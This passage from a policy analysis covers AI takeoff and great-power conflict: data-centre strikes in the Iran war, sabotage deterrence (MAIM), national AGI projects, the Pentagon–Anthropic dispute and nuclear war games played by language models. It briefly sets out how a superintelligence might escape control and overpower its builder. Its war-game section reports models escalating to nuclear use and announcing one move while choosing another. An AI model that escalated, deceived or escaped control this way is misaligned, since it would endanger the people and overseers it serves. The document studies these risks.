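The war between Iran, the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, provides some evidence about physical attacks. On 1 March Iran used Shahed 136 drones to hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls this series of attacks on commercial data centres unprecedented. Soon afterwards another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at that site.

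The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported at the time that the disruption to Amazon's customers was local and limited. The company divides each of its regions into at least three zones, so that other data centres can take over when one fails. But the zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and their fences and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

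On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore the data held only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Amazon was still replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update in the coming months. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

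Egypt Independent, a news site, reports a second Iranian attack, with missiles, on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, so the first drone may not explain the long outage. The UAE site is probably better evidence of what a few cheap drones can do. Egypt Independent also counts at least five data centres in the Gulf region attacked by Iran or the United States, and DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) includes facilities in Iran among those hit.

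These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, because large data centres were easy to hit and slow to repair. But most of the work moved elsewhere, which supports Wildeford and Delaney. An AI company could similarly keep copies of its models in other countries, but it would have more trouble finding somewhere else to train its next model. A big training run needs many advanced chips working closely together, and few sites have that many to spare.

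Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as a way to hurt the United States and its Gulf allies. If Iran also hoped to scare the Gulf states away from AI, it seems to have failed. Soliman (2026), *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks did not end the region's ambitions. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres, a kind of protection that MAIM's supporters want states to avoid.

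The war is little evidence of whether a MAIM attack would escalate, because the two sides were already fighting. But it may have made such attacks easier to imagine. When Wildeford and Delaney wrote their essay, they could describe missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. After the first strikes, the Carnegie analyst Sam Winter-Levy told reporters that he expected many more, including outside the Middle East, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

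### Why would a state stop?

Even reliable sabotage might fail to deter. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. It might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

Some invented numbers show how serious this objection is. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, obeying the threat is worth O, and suffering sabotage is worth L. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth 100(1 − s) + Ls. The state is better off obeying when

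s > (100 − O)/(100 − L)

| What the state faces | O | L | How often sabotage must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must give up advanced AI, and an attack would destroy only the project | 0 | −5 | 95% |
| It may keep ordinary AI, and an attack would destroy its whole AI programme | 20 | −5 | 76% |
| It must give up advanced AI, and an attack would spread to other targets | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| It may keep ordinary AI, and an attack would spread to other targets | 20 | −100 | 40% |

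The first row is the situation Rehman and colleagues describe. Sabotage would have to succeed almost every time, a far higher success rate than the evidence on Stuxnet or the Gulf data centres would justify expecting.

Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is closest to the second row. They would limit the threat to especially dangerous methods, above all a recursion, so that a state could comply and still develop AI in safer ways. They add that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing every request for inspections.

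But MIRI thinks a narrow ban on recursion draws the line too late. An earlier line would give more warning, but states would have to give up more to obey it, so they would be more inclined to defy it. This seems to be the hardest problem for MAIM, and neither side of the debate has solved it.

The last two rows rely on punishment, meaning threats to targets other than the AI project. MIRI expects MAIM to drift toward punishment because sabotage alone is too weak, and warns that threats of punishment are usually less stable than threats to make a project fail. It does see some hope in the fact that leaders often dislike gambling, so they might avoid a project that would probably end in failure or a crisis even if the average result looked good. But fear of a rival's success could make them unusually willing to gamble.

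More rivals would make successful sabotage more likely. If each had an independent 60% chance of stopping a project, two would stop it 84% of the time and four would stop it 97% of the time, enough to deter even in the first row. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because good backups would defeat all of them, and each rival might leave the sabotage to the others. Obeying the threat would also be less attractive, since a state that stopped would need to know that every rival had stopped too.

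### Who did it, and what happens next?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage would be hard to trace, especially if AI systems could imitate the habits of another country's hackers. Under MAD, everyone would have known where the missiles came from. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require attribution because it doesn't depend on retaliation. The prospect of losing a training run can deter a state even if it has no idea which rival would be responsible.

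Hidden sabotage can set a rival back, but it can't serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that others object and may go further. If the rival's engineers mistake the sabotage for a hardware fault, they will fix the fault and carry on. To send the warning, the attacker has to reveal itself, which makes retaliation more likely. If it stays hidden and there are several rivals, the victim may punish the wrong one.

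Retaliation for sabotage could be severe. Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

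Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They also argue that the alternative may be worse, because a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

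The argument about self-defence is unlikely to matter much in a crisis. An American president whose country had just lost a data centre to Chinese missiles would probably see that as an attack on the United States, whatever strategists had written about bids for dominance. The comparison with preventive war is stronger, because a cyberattack that delays a training run makes it easier for both governments to back down than an air campaign does. But this helps only if the cyberattack works, because a failed one reveals the attacker's fears and gives the victim a reason to hurry.

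Some of MAIM's critics would drop threats altogether. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice.

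### Giving many countries an off switch

The debate over MAIM has focused mostly on the United States and China. A proposed multi-sovereign version would give many more countries the power to stop a dangerous project. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few closely monitored sites and develop AI there for its members. If a member broke the rules, the body could cut off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. The members would also hold remote off switches that a large minority, perhaps 30%, could trigger together. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities.

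The table shows how such a vote might work if each member had a 10% chance of wanting to stop a safe project and a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous one. These numbers are also invented.

| Members | Votes needed | Chance of stopping a safe project | Chance of stopping a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 84% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 99% |

Adding members reduces both kinds of mistake. If any one of five members could act alone, as under ordinary MAIM, at least one would stop a safe project 41% of the time. Adding members would help less if they relied on the same intelligence, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A frightened state could also still launch missiles after losing the vote.

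The body would also have to exist before a fast takeoff began, and the countries with the most chips have the least reason to join it. The United States would be giving any three of the body's ten members the power to switch off its AI industry. Supporters suggest that countries such as France and Britain could apply pressure by announcing in advance what would make them intervene. If the United States still refused, these countries would have to threaten to sabotage the projects of an ally that is also a much stronger nuclear power.

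## What changes when national defence and AI development merge?

Deterrence and inspection work better when a rival can tell a company's commercial project from a state's bid for dominance. A takeoff would make the two harder to tell apart, because it would give governments and AI companies more reasons to work together. The United States had no single national AGI project in early December 2026. But its armed forces and intelligence agencies already relied on private AI companies, and officials had begun to influence what those companies researched and released.

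### Why governments and AI companies need each other

Companies own the leading AI models, sell access to them and update them constantly, whereas governments owned every atomic bomb in the 1940s. As these models become more important in war, governments will be less willing to leave them in private hands.

AI companies need government help with security. They can encrypt their models and hire guards, but a foreign intelligence service may still bribe or blackmail an employee. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. A government can offer counterintelligence and isolated networks, although some researchers might leave rather than work under surveillance. Companies also need electricity, land and chips, and governments control the building permits and export licences.

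Governments want to use the models themselves and to keep dangerous results secret. These motives can persist even during a bitter quarrel with a developer. After the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products in March 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, kept testing the company's Mythos model as a tool for hacking foreign networks. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a recently departed official as saying that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

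Takeoff speed limits what kind of merger is possible. In a two-week takeoff, a government could only seize existing laboratories or rely on existing agreements. Over a year or two, it could vet staff and move work to secure sites. It would probably need a slow takeoff to build its own leading laboratory from scratch.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a state-led project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no start-up could be trusted to protect and manage superintelligence, and predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought this might be a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies rather than outright nationalisation. He expected China to try to build or steal superintelligence, and argued that the United States therefore had to build it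 first, preferably with enough of a lead to slow down for safety work near the end.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Most American politicians didn't want to go that far. Katzke and Futerman noted a month later that the usual aim in Washington was a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

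The case for racing is strong if China will race whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a rational government might then go ahead despite a terrible risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, they would wait.

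### The Manhattan Trap

In their reply to Aschenbrenner and the commission, Katzke and Futerman start by accepting two assumptions behind the race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden jump in power and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a state would have to get past three dangers to win, and the race would make each one worse.

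The first danger is war. If American leaders can see that superintelligence would put China at their mercy, Chinese leaders can see it too, and they have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of this in only three ways:

- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
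- The United States might hide the project. But its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win. But this requires a race so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If China can steal American AI research, it will keep up and the United States will gain little by racing. Security good enough to prevent the theft would deprive China of a peaceful way to keep up and give it more reason to use force.

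The second danger is losing control of the AI. To give a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to outclass every other advanced AI as well as every army, so its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast. Researchers would have little time to test whether methods that controlled the last version still worked on the next, and a race would draw staff and money away from that work. If the system escaped control, a machine able to outclass every army would also be strong enough to defeat the state that built it.

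The third danger is that whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project director or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that American democracy would survive the project. They think the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A secret race would not allow the time and public debate needed to work out how to build such a system.

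#### Is restraint realistic?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of the race make it a trust dilemma rather than an unavoidable prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their description of the game only fits this version.) If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above about 11%, so they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

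That threshold depends heavily on the payoff of zero for being the only one to hold back. A state that cares most about survival should regard being at a rival's mercy as a disaster, not as slightly worse than a race. If that payoff is −20 instead, the state must be 72% sure that its rival will also hold back. If a race between the two is also disastrous, at −10, the figure falls to 56%. Restraint is still possible with these numbers, but it requires much better inspections than it would with the original payoffs.

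The argument about war also has a gap, because China might understand the danger and still not attack. Katzke and Futerman think China might gamble on a limited strike, but the conditions in the RAND study of preventive attack make that look unlikely. The trap is therefore a strong objection to anyone who is certain that superintelligence means dominance. It is a weaker objection to a government that expects a large but not decisive advantage and wants a national project mainly to stop theft.

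### How a merger would affect the risk of war

A merger would leave fewer competitors at home, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But the remaining competitors would be states, which may mind losing to each other more than companies do. The table uses the precipice model from earlier, with public capabilities and µ = 1, to compare the enmity level used there (0.5) with full enmity (1).

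| Probability of an AI disaster | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 67% | 83% |
| Two national projects | 42% | 67% |

Merging five companies into two national projects would reduce the risk if enmity stayed the same. But if the merger also doubled enmity, the risk would stay at 67%.

Foreign governments would also know less about American progress. Much of what Beijing can learn about it now comes from published test results and outside assessments such as METR's. A classified project would produce neither, but its existence would be hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the two governments must be working on a bomb. A rival that knows a project exists, but can't tell how close it is to success, has good reason to assume it is close.

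Laboratories and data centres would become more obvious military targets. Under the laws of war, an attacker may treat a civilian building as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a similar argument to justify attacking Amazon's data centres in March 2026. But a strike on a national project would plainly be a strike on the state, so the attacker would have to expect heavier retaliation. This could deter some sabotage but make the rest more likely to lead to war.

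Finally, rivals could mistake business decisions for state policy. A company might delay a model to fix a bug, or buy more chips to serve more customers. If the government reviews that company's models before release and uses them in war, a Chinese analyst can't safely assume the reasons are commercial.

### One national project or several?

Supporters of a single project want to pool scarce chips and researchers and guard only one site. A single project would also give foreign governments one body to negotiate with and end the race between domestic companies.

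But Katzke and Futerman warn that strict security would probably concentrate the work at one site, leaving it vulnerable to a single strike. If an attacker had an 80% chance of disabling any one laboratory, and each attack succeeded or failed independently, it would have an 80% chance of stopping a national project housed in one laboratory but only a 33% chance of disabling five separate laboratories. That makes a preventive attack on a single project more tempting. Supporters of MAIM might see this vulnerability as useful.

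Theft involves a similar trade-off, because five companies give spies more targets than a single project does, but a spy inside a single project might get everything. If several laboratories had similar AI, it might also be harder for the head of any one of them to seize power, the third danger Katzke and Futerman describe.

Several companies under common security rules seem less likely to lead to war than one national project, because they give a rival no single target and are less clearly a state's bid for dominance. A merger reduces the risk of an accident if it doesn't make the two countries much more hostile. The United States has so far kept several suppliers, though mainly so that its armed forces don't depend on any one of them.

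### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By early 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but it still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department gave its staff up to 180 days to remove them. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

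Hegseth argued that a missile maker doesn't tell the armed forces how to use its missiles. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated basic rights. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, Anthropic learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the 3 January raid on Venezuela. An Anthropic official worried that the company had never checked whether the model could compile target lists reliably.

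Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and courts have ruled differently on the two resulting designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon can still choose another supplier under this ruling. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important military operations to fail.

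Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

Accounts of the ban's effects also conflict. Pentagon officials said in August that nearly all military systems that once used Claude had switched to other models. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's software by 1 September, but within a month it told them they could keep it for the time being. A Pentagon official called this temporary and insisted that the order to remove Anthropic's products was absolute. Meanwhile the NSA was still using Mythos, officially as an experiment.

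A Chinese analyst trying to work out whether Anthropic is part of the American war effort would find that the Pentagon had banned the company, but that an agency within the Pentagon was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. This dispute has public court records, and outsiders would have to guess at far more if a project were classified.

### Google and the classified networks

Other companies accepted broader terms. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai based largely on American and British news reports, describes an agreement that Google had reportedly signed by 28 April. The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without suitable human control, but gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

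On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put advanced AI on its classified networks. After a late addition, they covered eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Fudan University's analysis argues that using many suppliers weakens each one's ability to set limits, because the military can switch to another. In August a defence official told The New York Times that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

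Merging defence and AI development weakens Katzke and Futerman's hope that inspectors could monitor superintelligence projects without exposing other secrets. They think this could work because such projects would look different from ordinary AI work and wouldn't yet be part of the wider economy. They also suggest keeping the largest training centres away from the computers that run military AI. But as the leading companies take on more military work, inspectors might see more secrets, and the United States will be less willing to let them in.

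### AI in targeting

The Iran war showed how much the American military already relied on such systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. In May the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that American forces had used it in a campaign against 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Washington Technology reported in March that military planners, including some in the Middle East, were still using Anthropic's products. By August the Pentagon said it had stopped using them in Maven, though it continued to use Maven itself.

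At such a pace, people may approve suggestions they have no time to check. On 28 February an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. An American official said anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. No public evidence shows that AI chose the target, and the Fudan analysis doesn't claim it did. It uses the case to explain why investigators would need records of how a target got onto a list.

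Maven is evidence that armies don't always take years to adopt AI, though it had been in development for years before the war, and software that runs on existing networks and directs existing missiles is the easiest kind to adopt. Autonomous weapons will be a harder test of how quickly armies can adopt AI. For the 2027 financial year, the administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May that the policy on such weapons "absolutely needs updating".

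### Export controls and secret reviews

In June 2026 the administration cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful AI for foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had built it. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions only Mythos and attributes the ban to officials' alarm at what it could do. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, names both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and presents the controls as a response to the director's comparison.

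The episode shows how a rival might misread a confused policy. For two weeks, Chinese officials could reasonably have suspected that the United States had found a decisive weapon and was locking it away. The New York Times journalists thought the ban looked like an overreaction in hindsight.

Policy on reviewing new models changed just as quickly. In May President Trump dropped a draft order that would have required a 90-day government review, after advisers warned that it would help Chinese competitors. In August officials told the leading companies that the government would review new models after all, except open ones, whose code anyone can adapt. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) then reported that company executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under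 Clayton, whose members include Emil Michael.

The government seems to have gone further in private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret system of regulation.

The most direct case of an intelligence agency trying to steer the laboratories' work is the NSA's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic stop their cryptography research and limit any later work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story of 3 December, according to which the NSA made the request some weeks earlier. On 5 December the companies announced that they had separately found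 mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

The next day VandeHei confirmed that the administration had requested a pause but could not establish whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the stories. It is therefore unclear whether any pause took place or is still in force.

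A real pause might make both theft and accidents less likely, but it can't reassure a rival if it is secret. If China had learned in November that American companies were moving their codebreaking research into a small team linked to the NSA, it would probably have concluded that the United States was building a weapon. China would be much less likely to conclude that from a public pause that outsiders could check, though it would also learn that the research was worth stealing.

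### What the Chinese military is buying

China has a policy of merging civilian and military technology, called military-civil fusion. Its state-owned arms manufacturers have struggled to develop advanced AI, so the armed forces increasingly turn to commercial companies. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 requests for AI-related goods and services that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read many of those about command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

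They found experiments in every area of warfare. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict political unrest, create deepfakes or find hidden entry points in computer networks. Many were for ways to counter American strengths, including sensors to detect ships and submarines. If such sensors worked well enough, they could eventually threaten the submarines that American nuclear deterrence depends on.

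China's armed forces seem especially interested in AI that helps commanders make decisions, partly because they don't trust their own officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying on such systems could lead to miscalculation. American diplomats might also have to learn to send signals that Chinese software would interpret correctly.

Most of the contracts were small and many were due within three to six months, which suggests the military was quickly trying out many ideas. But the requests show what the military wanted, not whether anything worked or entered service. They also exclude classified purchases, and the definition of "AI-related" was broad enough to cover data collection and some hardware.

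### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

The case for an American national project depends largely on China racing too, and the evidence that it is racing is weak. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The CSET study is consistent with that view, as it describes a military trying to use existing AI, including DeepSeek's language models. This fits Mueller's idea of China as a fast follower better than it fits a crash programme.

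But procurement notices are unlikely to reveal such a programme, because a government racing in secret wouldn't advertise for suppliers. The requests also stop at the end of 2024, before the events that alarmed Washington in 2026, and China may have changed its mind since. By August 2026 some Chinese officials had privately raised arms control for AI. That suggests they take the technology seriously, but a government might propose limits because it wants to avoid a race or because it is losing one.

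How China uses its chips is probably a better guide to its intentions. Experts think China is still years behind in making the most advanced chips, so a serious attempt to reach superintelligence first would probably mean taking scarce chips away from other uses and concentrating them in a few places. Foreign intelligence services might notice this, but they would find it much harder to tell whether China had decided to race or was responding to a race it believed the United States had already begun.

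## What have war games, simulations and near misses shown?

No government has had to respond to an AI takeoff, so researchers have people or language models act out similar crises. Near misses in real military operations add some evidence. Games can bring out behaviour that a formal model omits, such as confusion or a refusal to back down. But the designers choose the story, the rules and the players, and any of these choices can lead to a war in the game that real leaders would avoid.

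### Games about the race

In Intelligence Rising, players act out a race to build advanced AI. Typically, four teams play technology companies and governments such as China and the United States, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In a 2024 paper, the game's developers wrote that the companies generally end up racing each other, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Teams also compete for researchers, data and computing power. Disruptions to the chip supply slow progress but don't stop it, and they make the situation less stable. MIRI's tabletop exercises on sabotage produced a similar result.

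In simulations, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The simulations' developers say they have grown more concerned about this.

The theory of preventive war predicts that a laggard will behave this way, but "sometimes" could mean one session in three or one in thirty. The developers also designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players start by assuming that AI could become powerful enough to fight over. Because nobody dies in a game, a team that expects to lose may take a gamble that a real cabinet would refuse.

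RAND's Two Moonshots exercise gives a better idea of how officials might reason if they thought time was short. In Girven's description of the scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support. RAND ran the exercise six times, and Smith and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought reaching AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

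Players who faced the same scenario therefore gave different advice because they believed different things about AI. This supports Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs matter more than the real rate of progress. The game is weaker evidence that those beliefs caused the aggression, because RAND didn't assign them at random. A player who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to see a first-mover advantage and to recommend a tough response. An aggressive response could also be something short of an attack, such as giving the American company the help it asked for.

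Girven adds that the need for credible technical verification came up across the six runs. Without such verification, a government might mobilise against a rival or rush to support a company because of a sales pitch.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test of language models in conflict, using war games between invented nations. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

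*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used longer crises and gave the players more ways to bluff. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

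On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both players chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

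In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning a strike on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of the times it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
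| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule turned a smaller nuclear action into a larger one.

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. In the 268 cases where Payne could observe what followed a nuclear action, the other side de-escalated 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

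Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules rewarded escalation. A player that chose a more severe action than its opponent gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and won outright once it had gained enough. A player that conceded while its opponent attacked would lose ground quickly. A model could learn this from a few turns, so the 95% figure is partly a result of the rules.

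Some of the games involved a rising power and a declining one, which makes them especially relevant to an AI race. In all of these, models generated arguments that they had to act before the balance shifted, as the theory of preventive war predicts. But the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. The models were also trained on much human writing about strategy, so they may only have repeated a familiar argument that fit the prompt.

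### Why other tests found far less nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked AI models single questions instead of running whole games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on nuclear escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to advise a nuclear-armed state either to do nothing or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

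Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because Payne counted every game in which either side used nuclear weapons on any turn. Those games lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would contain at least one. The rules and the way threats built up between the players probably explain the rest of the gap. A small risk in each piece of advice can therefore become a large risk over a long crisis.

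The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once could be advised to make a nuclear threat, without learning that the model would have suggested a diplomatic note on a second attempt. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

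Jensen and colleagues also tested what happened when they told the models that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it matters for a takeoff because officials who feared a rival's superintelligence would probably describe the situation to their human or AI advisers as a threat to national survival.

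The state the model was advising mattered more. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference may not be a bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

It is still unclear why models escalate, as League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They ran a similar game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. Better training might reduce the escalation if it comes from the models, but if it comes from the scenarios and rules, the same model might behave quite differently in a real command centre. Newer models have also replaced the ones in Payne's games, as Payne expected.

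### Would people have done better?

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's games had no human players. Two earlier studies each compared people with models in a crisis over Taiwan and got opposite results.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and players simulated by AI models the same two-move game between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious weakness in an adviser meant to predict a particular foreign leader's behavior.

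In a war game described in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, a National Security Council made up of humans was more aggressive than one that relied on AI. The human council sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. But it decided against using force to defend Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. Americans also played the Chinese side, so they may have reacted as Americans would.

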